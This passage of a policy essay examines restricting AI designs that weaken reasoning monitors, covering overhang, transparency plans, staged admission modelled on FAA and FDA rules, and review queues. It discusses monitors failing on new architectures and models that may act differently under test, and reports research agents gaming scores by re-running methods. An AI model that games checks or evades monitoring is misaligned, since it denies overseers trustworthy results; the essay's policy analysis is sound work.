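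Governments could remove more of the antitrust risk. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines how antitrust policy could allow cooperation on safety. Felstead has since proposed in Lawfare that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission promise to judge good-faith safety work by the rule of reason. The agencies have opened a public inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors. A statute would be cleaner, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring by doing so, but Felstead sees no sign that Congress will pass one soon.

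### Open models and China

An American law would not bind developers elsewhere, and some of them already use loops. Two Chinese companies have published the weights of the small looped models described earlier, Nanbeige and ByteDance's Ouro. Nanbeige's developers pretrained it on 28 trillion tokens. By Raschka's account, two passes through the loop kept only about 75% of the token efficiency of a standard architecture, so a rival that copied the looped design would save storage without clearly getting ahead.

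Open-weight developers cannot hide a design for long, because anyone can read the code when they release the model. Enforcing the restriction is harder, because nobody can recall the weights and a government can't easily punish a foreign company. These developers also lose less by giving up readable reasoning, since they don't monitor most of the people who run their models. They have powerful supporters as well. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* notes that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others backed a letter presenting openness as the path to safety days before the employees' letter.

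An open model with an unusual design isn't necessarily dangerous. *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning* found that Google DeepMind's text diffusion model still performs well when only the most likely token for each position passes between drafts, which strengthens the earlier evidence that people can monitor it. An international rule that banned every departure from the ordinary transformer would lose support and do little to improve safety.

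How long American developers could keep to a restriction on their own depends on their lead. Suppose they were six months ahead of a Chinese rival that had equal computing power and adopted every forbidden improvement. If the restriction set them back 2.5 months a year, the lead would last a little over two years, and if it set them back 1.3 months a year, more than four. A latent-reasoning design that was ten times as efficient would give the rival about eleven months of progress, enough to erase the lead in one step.

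Export controls on chips could lengthen these periods by denying the rival equal computing power. Amodei wants the United States to keep such controls while it seeks an agreement with China. He and Mowshowitz both think the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. It could let either side explain an accidental breach before the other retaliated, but neither government would learn from it which designs the other was training.

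## What happens to better designs that are held back?

A developer that keeps to vetted designs may still discover better ones. If a rule stops it from training them at full size, the improvements accumulate unused, which researchers call an overhang. The danger is that developers could apply all these improvements at once when the rule ends or when one of them stops following it.

"Overhang" usually refers to computing power. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* uses it to mean how far leading companies could quickly improve their systems if they wanted to and were allowed to, especially by scaling up training compute. A cap on the size of training runs creates this kind of overhang, because factories keep making chips that nobody may use for a bigger run. A design restriction does not, because developers can use new chips to train bigger models of a vetted design, but it does leave knowledge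 unused.

A sudden release of withheld designs could be harder for safety tools to handle than a sudden increase in chips. A developer that gets more chips can train a larger model of a familiar design, and the tools may still work on it. If it were suddenly free to use withheld designs, it would train models on which the tools had failed or had not been tested, and it might combine several of those designs in one model. Designs also spread more easily than chips, because an engineer can memorize a design and take it elsewhere, while moving and running 10,000 chips takes trucks and a large power supply.

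### How the stock grows

Suppose new architectures would have made training 1.7 times as efficient each year, the cautious estimate from earlier. After two years, the withheld designs would make training about 2.9 times as efficient (1.7 × 1.7). The table also shows a rate of 1.3, which fits the historical evidence better. The months in the table are how long developers would take to make the same gain at their present overall pace, about a 13-fold increase in effective compute each year.

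| Years of restriction | 1.3× a year | 1.7× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3× (1 month) | 1.7× (2.5 months) |
| 2 | 1.7× (2.5 months) | 2.9× (5 months) |
| 5 | 3.7× (6 months) | 14× (12 months) |

The stock of held-back designs makes cheating more tempting. The five-week lead calculated earlier, for a cheater discovered after six months, assumed that the cheater built up its advantage from nothing. After two years of restriction, it could use the whole stock in its first training run and gain five months. If inspectors caught half of all violations, the penalty needed to deter cheating would rise from a setback of ten weeks to one of more than ten months. A rival with the same stock could respond with its own training run, but only if it noticed the cheating in time.

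Gan (2026) shows in *Agreements Have a Clock* how accumulation of this sort can make an agreement harder to sustain. The paper models a leading country and a follower that pause together while their chips keep accumulating. At the start, a follower that secretly resumed work would need 12 months to catch the paused leader. After one year of the pause it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, even though the capability gap has not changed. The leader has less time to respond, so deterring cheating takes closer monitoring. In Gan's example, after about month 19 the monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to about month 32. These dates depend on Gan's illustrative payoffs. The model does not include withheld designs, but a stock of them would shorten the follower's catch-up time much as extra chips do.

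### Why the stock may be smaller than it looks

The factor of 2.9 assumes that the withheld ideas work at full scale, but some would not. If there were ten ideas that each seemed to give a factor of 1.11 in small experiments, and half of them failed in a large run, the other five would together give a factor of about 1.7.

Small experiments can also underrate designs, because some designs help only in large runs, as Davidson notes. So nobody could accurately measure the stock of held-back designs while the restriction was in force.

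Gains also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's components were together worth 7.9, not 21.7. If small tests of withheld designs overstated their combined value by the same proportion on a logarithmic scale, a stock that seemed to be worth 2.9 would be worth about 2.

The stock of better designs held back grows only if somebody does the research, and teams have less reason to work on a design their company cannot train. If companies did a third as much of this research and the gains fell in proportion, the stock would be worth about 1.4 after two years.

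A cap on research computing would have a similar effect without requiring a list of forbidden designs. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose moving computing power from capabilities research to customers and safety work. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a runaway acceleration of AI research by AI) by a year. They expect that to be too little on its own, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

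### What carries over from the debate on pausing AI

Opponents of a pause in AI development often argue that it would end in a dangerous leap. *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a 2023 essay, objects that they conflate the claim that this risk makes a pause harmful overall with the claim that it makes a pause less helpful than it seems.

The evidence on withheld designs supports the claim about helpfulness. If developers could apply five months of stored progress at once, they would soon be roughly where they would have been without the restriction. Anyone claiming that the restriction did harm overall would have to argue that a sudden arrival is worse than an earlier, gradual one. It might be, since safety researchers would face several unfamiliar designs at the same time. But they would also have had two more years to prepare, provided the rule let them study those designs.

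A comment on the same essay gives the usual argument about chips: if Nvidia releases three generations during a three-year pause, each four times as good as the last, a billion dollars then buys 64 times as much computing power. This argument doesn't apply to a design restriction alone, because the chips stay in use. But if governments also capped the size of training runs and then lifted both rules together, the chip and design overhangs would multiply, and 64 times 2.9 is about 186. The commenter also expects a pause to cover only the largest training runs while research on smaller models continues, much of it by hobbyists. A design restriction that applied only above some scale would leave the same research open.

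AI Impacts asks whether growth after a pause would resume at its old rate or catch up to where it would have been without the pause. For AI designs, the answer depends mostly on what research the rule allowed. If researchers had developed better designs and stored them, developers could catch up within a training run or two. Otherwise, progress would resume at its old rate.

*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looks for precedents outside AI. A comment on it suggests the naval treaties that followed the First World War as an example. The United States built better ships within the weight limits, Britain used a loophole, Italy misreported the weight of its vessels, and Japan left the treaties when it reached the limits. Developers could respond to a design restriction in any of these ways. A stock of withheld designs would most help a developer that abandoned the restriction,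 as Japan did the treaties.

### Forbidding, shelving or publishing

A rule could ban research on new designs altogether, as Article VIII of the draft treaty would for methods that make general-purpose models much more capable. This would leave the smallest stock of unused designs, but it would defeat the purpose of a restriction meant to last until safety tools catch up, because researchers cannot test a tool on a design that nobody may build, even at small scale.

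As a middle course, developers could shelve new designs, trying them in small models but not using them in large ones. This would give safety researchers the test models they need. But each company would then hold a private stock of designs, and its rivals could only guess how large it was. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* warns that a company that had privately begun work on latent reasoning might even try to persuade the government that the technique was less dangerous than it sounds, in the hope of gaining from it.

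That document supplements Plan A, which takes the third course and publishes the research. The AI Futures Project set out the plan in July 2026 in *AI 2040*, a scenario it recommends rather than predicts. In it, the United States and China agree to regulate AI together, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They trace existing chips and move them to data centres that both can audit. Nearly all research becomes public, including code and algorithms, but model weights stay inside the data centres. Outsiders can buy time on the same machines to run their own experiments. Once a new design is public, the two governments can discuss it and perhaps ban it.

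Publishing designs would weaken the reason to develop dangerous ones. A company that gave up monitorability for a more efficient design would immediately share the advantage with its competitors, so it would gain little. Companies also wouldn't need to work on latent reasoning in case a rival was doing so, because they could see that none was.

*Total research transparency would be nice*, a Planned Obsolescence post by a METR employee, also argues that publishing research would let outsiders see for themselves how companies train their models. For METR's report on risks at frontier companies, evaluators had to justify each question in advance. They could ask whether models had architectures that let them reason in "neuralese", and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all said no, but they could not ask a company to describe its training in detail. The writer concedes that full transparency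 would wipe out extremely valuable company secrets and much of the American lead, and expects a more limited system based on outside auditors.

The main drawback is that hidden projects could read the research too. The transparency plan estimates very roughly that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak if companies published everything. About 47% would leak if researchers worked at a guarded site they could leave and only edited reports were published, and 14% if neither people nor reports could leave. From a stock of designs worth a factor of 2.9, a hidden project would then gain a factor of about 2.0, 1.6 or 1.2. The shares for designs alone are probably higher, because the estimates also cover large datasets, which are much harder to smuggle out than a description of an architecture.

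Another commenter on *AI 2040* would confine advanced knowledge to researchers with security clearance, and have American and Chinese officials work in each other's laboratories. Someone pointed out in reply that both governments would then know of any very efficient algorithm, and either could run it in secret. The commenter mainly hoped to delay such an algorithm, and thought it would be very bad news even if only the two governments had it.

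### The objection that frontier models need less computing power

Plan A can safely publish only if hidden projects lack the chips to use what they read. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips, and thinks a project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That estimate depends on slow algorithmic progress. If public algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, a project with 1.5% of the chips could train in about two years and four months what everyone else together could train at the start. So the plan limits algorithmic progress and gets most of its improvement from more chips, which, as *Additional research for Plan A* notes, do not spread to hidden projects the way algorithms do.

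A commenter on *AI 2040* noticed a drawback of holding back algorithms while building ever more chips. A breakthrough is then worth more, because so much computing power is ready to run it. Another commenter would instead limit the supply of chips and let algorithms advance, and guesses that this would in many cases gain 15 to 30 years. That would leave no stock of withheld designs, but developers could then use designs that defeat the safety tools.

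Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models took under 10^26 operations, which led backslashN to question Plan A's reliance on monitoring chips. One respondent agreed that hidden projects looked easier than Plan A had modelled, and concluded that the pause could not last as long.

The plan had already allowed for hidden projects able to do such runs. One estimate for Plan A gave a secret project the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips, without accounting for the chance that inspectors would find it. At full speed, that many chips could perform 10^26 operations in under a day. The disclosure changes how capable the resulting model would be and how small a project could be and still succeed. About 13,000 chips could do the same run in three months.

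The objection is strongest against publishing the methods. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, so its total computing is large, though its training runs may be modest. A hidden project would need to repeat many of the experiments to discover the same methods. If Anthropic published the methods, the project would need only enough chips for the final run. According to IT之家, McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do, which suggests that publication would help many other developers too.

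### Would AI researchers find the designs anyway?

Keeping a design secret achieves little if other people's AI systems can quickly rediscover it. So far they have not been good at this. In Epoch AI's experiment, neither model came close to matching a method that human researchers had already invented. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* includes the argument that sudden leaps in architecture that work with far less computing power than frontier models use have been rare. Many designs also show their advantage only in large runs, which outsiders cannot afford. One commenter on *AI 2040* guesses, without giving evidence, that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale in this way.

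But this evidence could soon be out of date, since Kinniment and colleagues find that the abilities AI needs for AI research are improving rapidly. Researchers also search faster when they know there is something to find. The leak about Astra revealed no code, but every competitor learned from it that looping was probably worth trying at full scale.

Gan's model gives a way to estimate what secrecy is worth. A follower closes the gap through its own research and by copying a share of the remaining gap each month. If the leader stands still, the time to catch up is

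months = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

where G is the gap at the start, a is how much of it the follower closes each month through its own research, and δ is the share it copies each month. Take a gap of 29.5 units, one unit of research a month and copying of 13.2%. The follower catches up in 12 months. If perfect secrecy stopped the copying, it would need 29.5 months, so secrecy would be worth about a year and a half. Now suppose AI agents make the follower's own research three times as fast. It catches up in about 6 months with copying and 10 without, and secrecy is worth less than four months. Gan's own version has copying supply 81% of the follower's early progress, a figure that the model implies but nobody has measured.

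As AI researchers improve, the case for publishing better designs gets stronger, provided inspectors can monitor the large computing sites. They can't yet do this between rival countries. Publishing a design can't be undone, so governments would do better to get the monitoring working first. In the meantime, developers could shelve the designs and publish only what bears on safety, such as each design's serial depth and how well monitors worked on the small versions. Regulators could also keep the stock of shelved designs small by approving designs gradually as the tools pass their tests.

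## Admitting new designs in stages

Under staged admission, a developer could train a new design at increasing scale as safety tools passed tests on it. Pachocki's limit on pretraining loss works similarly, since developers would relax it only after reaching a milestone in monitoring. The closest thing to a published plan for admitting designs is Redwood Research's September 2026 proposal, made a week after Astra's release. It sets out the evidence companies should publish but leaves the decisions to them.

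### What Redwood wants companies to disclose

The proposal covers a company's "near-frontier" models, meaning its general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. These include research prototypes the company never releases. Redwood wants them covered so that public understanding of monitorability can keep up with research on new architectures.

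Redwood's externally verified reports on opaque serial depth, described earlier, would include the greatest depth of any model in more than trivial use. Evaluators might not need to see the architecture to verify the figures. Redwood thinks staff interviews could be enough if employees could also report false figures to the evaluator. Ideally, companies would also disclose whether their agents exchange internal states or store shared memories as internal states, which a depth figure can miss.

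A company could also measure how much a design change helps a model when it can't write out its reasoning. Suppose a 10-point rise in overall capability has usually come with a 6-point rise in the score without written reasoning. If a looped model gained 10 points overall and 15 without written reasoning, the loop would be helping hidden reasoning far more than the trend predicts. This measure would detect the effects of changes in training as well as in architecture.

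Redwood also wants companies to publish what they know about how monitorability varies with architecture and training. Ideally this would include stress tests, in which testers try to get a model to misbehave without its chain of thought revealing the misbehavior. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, check that the company had described them accurately, run their own experiments, and publish their findings without trade secrets. They would do this about every six months, and perhaps also whenever a new design produced a near-frontier model with much greater depth.

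The closest thing to an admission rule is a policy in which each company would explain which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would clear them, and how it weighs monitorability against performance. Redwood would like to know roughly how much research computing and how many researchers each company devotes to such architectures.

Redwood sets no stages and no limits on scale, and gives no outsider the power to refuse a design, so a company could publish a weak standard, meet it and go ahead. Reporting also begins only when a model is near the frontier, after the developer has paid for a large training run.

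### Four stages

The sequence below adds those missing pieces. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

| Stage | Largest training run | Evidence needed to enter | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small prototype | 10^23 operations | A filed description of the design and its calculated depth | The developer |
| Mid-scale model | 10^25 operations | Comparison with the vetted design at three small sizes, with every safety tool refitted | An outside evaluator, who publishes a yes or no |
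| Internal use | 10^26 operations | The same comparison at mid scale, a red-team test, and results close to the developer's forecast | A government agency with independent advisers |
| Release | No further training | Tests of the full-size model and its record in internal use | The same agency |

A training run of 10^23 operations uses about a third of the compute that GPT-3 took, so small teams could keep experimenting below that limit without permission. Larger runs would need outside review. The second limit, 10^25, is the level at which Anthropic wants regulation to start, and the third is more than most of this year's Claude models used.

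Internal use needs its own stage because a model can do harm before release. The Hugging Face attack arose during development, and a model inside a company can also work on its successors. During this stage the agency might allow only a hundred copies and deny them access to the code that trains other models. If the scheme were voluntary, a body like the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board could take the agency's place, though it would be less independent.

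If a developer trained both the new design and the vetted one at 10^21, 10^22, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 operations, the comparisons would use about 2.2 × 10^25 operations in all, or 22% of the full-size run. Half of that would go to the vetted design, which the developer may already have trained at those sizes.

### A looped transformer in the four stages

Suppose a developer wants to run the 60 layers of a vetted transformer twice before producing each token. It submits a calculated depth of 10,680, twice that of the vetted design, and states that the model will never run more than two passes per token in training or in use.

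At the prototype stage, the developer trains looped and ordinary models at three sizes and plants 1,000 cases of misbehaviour for each type of task. It sets the monitors to the same false-alarm rate on both designs. To pass, it must show with 95% confidence that the monitors' catch rate is no more than five percentage points lower on the looped models than on the ordinary ones, for every type of task.

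Whether a design passes can depend on the sample size. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of cases on the largest ordinary model and 88.5% on the looped one. With 1,000 cases each, the true gap could be as large as 4.2 points, and the design passes. With 200 cases each, it could be as large as 7.6 points, and the developer has to test more. If the rule only required that nobody had proved a decline, the developer would benefit from running the smaller test, because small tests rarely prove one.

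The standard has to apply to each type of task because an average can hide a large failure. In the Ouro experiment, doubling the number of passes sharply lowered the monitor's score on three of the eight tasks. If the other five scores had stayed the same, the average would have fallen by only eight points.

The gap between the two designs is 0.5, 1 and 1.5 points at the three small sizes, so the developer forecasts a gap of 2.5 points at 10^25 operations. The evaluator lets the developer go ahead, but the measured gap is six points, so the design stops at that stage. The developer finds that its probe, fitted to the first pass, works badly on the second. It fits a separate probe to each pass, which narrows the gap to two points, and the agency admits the design to internal use on condition that the developer keeps both probes running.

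The full-size model would then work inside the company for 60 days. If a monitor missed a serious incident in that time, the agency would send the design back to mid scale. Otherwise the developer could release the model with two passes. A third pass would raise the depth to 16,020 and require a new application.

All this might take eight months. By SMELT's estimate of the savings from looping, the developer would be at most about four weeks behind a rival that looped without permission, and could make up most of that once the agency admitted the design. An eight-month wait would be much harder to accept for a design ten times as efficient.

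### Novel features in aircraft

American aviation rules already have a way to admit unforeseen designs. Under *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes "special conditions" when a new feature falls outside its existing standards. These conditions must provide a level of safety equivalent to the existing rules.

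Boeing's 787 shows how this works and how it can fail. In 2004 Boeing told the FAA that it wanted to use lithium-ion batteries, which overheat more easily than older types. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007) set nine requirements for those batteries, which applied only to the 787. One required the design to rule out "self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure".

In January 2013 a battery caught fire on a 787 parked in Boston, and nine days later another 787 made an emergency landing in Japan after a battery failure. *Safety Recommendation* (2014), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, explains what went wrong in testing. In 2006 the battery's manufacturer short-circuited one cell by driving a nail through it. The neighbouring cells got hotter but did not fail, so Boeing concluded that a short circuit would not spread and left that test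 out of its certification plan, which the FAA approved.

The battery in the nail test was not connected to the electrical ground, although it would be in an aircraft, and it was not at its highest operating temperature. When NTSB investigators repeated the test at that temperature, the failure spread to every cell. FAA staff had relied mainly on Boeing's knowledge to decide which tests were necessary, although researchers in US Department of Energy programmes had known since about 2000 that such failures could spread. The investigators recommended bringing in a panel of independent experts as early as possible, because manufacturers have to settle on a design long before certification ends. The NTSB's final report also listed insufficient guidance for the FAA's certification engineers as a problem.

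An AI evaluator could easily make the same mistake. A monitor that does well on short questions to a single model may fail when hundreds of copies work for days with software tools. The evaluator would have to test the design as the developer will use it, and should consult people outside the company before choosing the tests.

Aviation rules also work in stages, letting two-engine airliners fly further from the nearest suitable airport as their engines prove reliable. For flights up to 120 minutes away, rules in the eCFR require the maker to keep in-flight engine shutdowns across the world's fleet at or below 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours, tightening to 0.02 once airlines have made the required fixes. The limit is 0.02 for up to 180 minutes and 0.01 beyond that. Some new combinations of aircraft and engine also need a system for tracking problems for at least the first 250,000 engine-hours,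 which is long enough to expect five shutdowns at a rate of 0.02.

Engine shutdowns are easy to count, but a count of sabotage by a model would leave out the successful cases, because the monitor would not have noticed them. Unlike an engine, a model might recognise a test and behave better during it, and might help design its successor. The FAA could compare new batteries with the safety record of old ones, whereas nobody has agreed how much monitorability is enough. An application to certify an airliner is valid for five years, and AI companies would release several generations of models in that time.

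### Medical devices that change after approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar problem with medical software that its makers keep improving. Since the end of 2022, US law has let a maker submit a "predetermined change control plan" with a device. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make the changes it describes without a new application for each one.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024; current version August 2025) explains what a plan should contain. The maker describes each planned change, such as retraining a program on new scans or accepting images from another make of scanner. It explains how it will make and test the change, including the score the new version must reach, and assesses the risks. The FDA recommends keeping a plan to a small number of specific changes. It will consider plans that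 let software update itself, but suggests limits on what the updates may do. A maker that departs from its plan can face seizure of the product or a court order.

A change plan would suit AI agents that make many small improvements to a vetted design. Reviewers could, for example, approve any increase in depth up to 10%, provided the monitor's catch rate stayed within a stated margin. The medical law also guards against gradual drift. When the FDA judges whether a new device is equivalent to an older one, the maker must compare the new device with the version of the older one that the FDA reviewed, without the later changes made under the plan.

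The comparison with medical devices fails because a planned change must keep a device within its intended use, such as finding tumours on a scan, while a general-purpose model has no single intended use and developers adopt new architectures to make models more capable. The FDA can also refuse a plan if the maker's quality controls are poor enough. AI developers have no comparable inspected quality controls, so a regulator would have less reason to trust tests that the developers ran themselves. A plan can also list only changes that somebody has thought of, but the designs that worry safety researchers most may come from an automated search.

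### When small models mislead

The stages depend on problems in large models also appearing in small ones, which may not happen. The forecast requirement helps, since a developer whose forecasts keep failing would lose the right to use small models as evidence. But a design could pass at 10^25 operations and no longer be monitorable at 10^26, and the developer would find out only after paying for the full run.

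Adding stages would make each jump smaller but take longer. If developers increase a model's size and its training data in equal proportion, a hundredfold increase in compute gives a model ten times as large, and a tenfold increase gives one about 3.2 times as large. The illustrative scheme allows the hundredfold jump between its first two limits, where a failure would have minor consequences, and the tenfold jump before internal use.

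Developers would press for admission throughout. By the end of the mid-scale stage, a developer would have spent about a fifth of the cost of a full run on the comparisons, so a refusal would be painful but much easier to accept than one after the full run. The default when the evaluator misses its deadline would also matter. If the design were admitted automatically, developers would gain by submitting complicated applications late. If it were refused, an underfunded evaluator could block every design. A fairer default would keep the design at its current scale and require the evaluator to explain the delay publicly.

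### How fast the queue would grow

AI could also propose designs faster than anyone could check them. Suppose one body reviews a single design at a time and takes a month on average, so that it can finish 12 a year. If applications arrive at random and reviews vary in length, a standard formula gives the average time from application to decision:

years to a decision = 1 / (reviews possible per year − applications per year)

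With 10 applications a year, the average is six months. With 11 it is a year, and with 12 or more the queue grows without limit. If agents raised the number to 30, the backlog would grow by 18 designs a year. A developer that applied after two years would find 36 designs ahead of it and wait three years. By then developers would also be holding back more designs and be more tempted to use them secretly.

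A limit on applications would be the simplest fix. If each of five developers could submit two designs a year, their agents could still try thousands of ideas in small models but would have to pick the best to submit. Since most new designs add little, this might lose only a small part of the possible gain.

Reviewers could also write standards for a whole class of designs in advance. The FAA (2017) did something similar for non-rechargeable lithium batteries, which nearly all new airliners had by then. It issued special conditions for particular models before receiving applications, because waiting for each application could cause costly delays. A standard for two-pass loops would save work in the same way, but nobody can write a standard for a class of designs until that class is familiar.

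### Can AI speed up the safety tools?

More hopefully, AI might speed up the checking too, which would shorten the queue. The best evidence is an August 2026 experiment by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, done in Anthropic's fellowship programme and reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They set teams of five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, one kind at a time. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. The agents shared their results and continued for up to 48 hours.

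A method's score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed, combined over three to five benchmarks. Chen and colleagues used the geometric mean, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another scored 30%, not the 50% a simple average would give. They report scores in the main runs from 26% for sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) to 96% for reward hacking, with deception at 82%. For every failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

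Twenty-eight researchers with a paper on one of the failures also spent up to eight hours each proposing a method. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers covered, after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and each agent score was inflated because it was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

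In a further test closer to the problem of successor models, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 could write training data but not change the training method, as a design restriction might require. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early Opus 4.8 scored 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full alignment training. The best attempt used only about 2,400 examples.

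These agents improved how models behave, but they did not build monitors or check whether a monitor works on an unfamiliar architecture, which is what a reviewer would need. Some of that work should suit them, because refitting a probe or a monitor also produces a score that an agent can try to raise. The score has to be hard to game, though, because the results did not generalise when agents optimised against only one benchmark.

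The experiment also shows that a method can pass a check despite side effects the check is too small to detect. The winning methods had to preserve general ability, yet the models' instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods still passed because the check had only 200 questions and could not detect a fall of less than about 11 to 13 points.

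The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, they re-ran the same method to get a lucky score. An agent preparing an application for a new design would have the same incentive. If a design that ought to fail had a 5% chance of passing on each try, it would have about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten tries. Chen and colleagues made each agent describe its method before seeing any result, and locked the description. A reviewer could require the same and count every attempt.

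The experiment also left out the hardest safety work. Its agents need a benchmark, so they can't look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has measured. Half an hour of training can't reveal problems that appear only when a model works for days. Nobody tested whether the improvements survive a lot of further reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues think alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

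The effect of such agents on the queue would depend on how much of each review they could do. Suppose a 30-day review consists of 15 days for refitting tools and planting misbehaviour, five for training test models and ten for people to check the results. If agents did the first part in one day, a review would take 16 days, and the body could finish about 22 a year instead of 12. Even if that part took no time, the body could finish only 24. With 30 applications a year, the queue would still grow, so the body would need more people to check results or a limit on applications.
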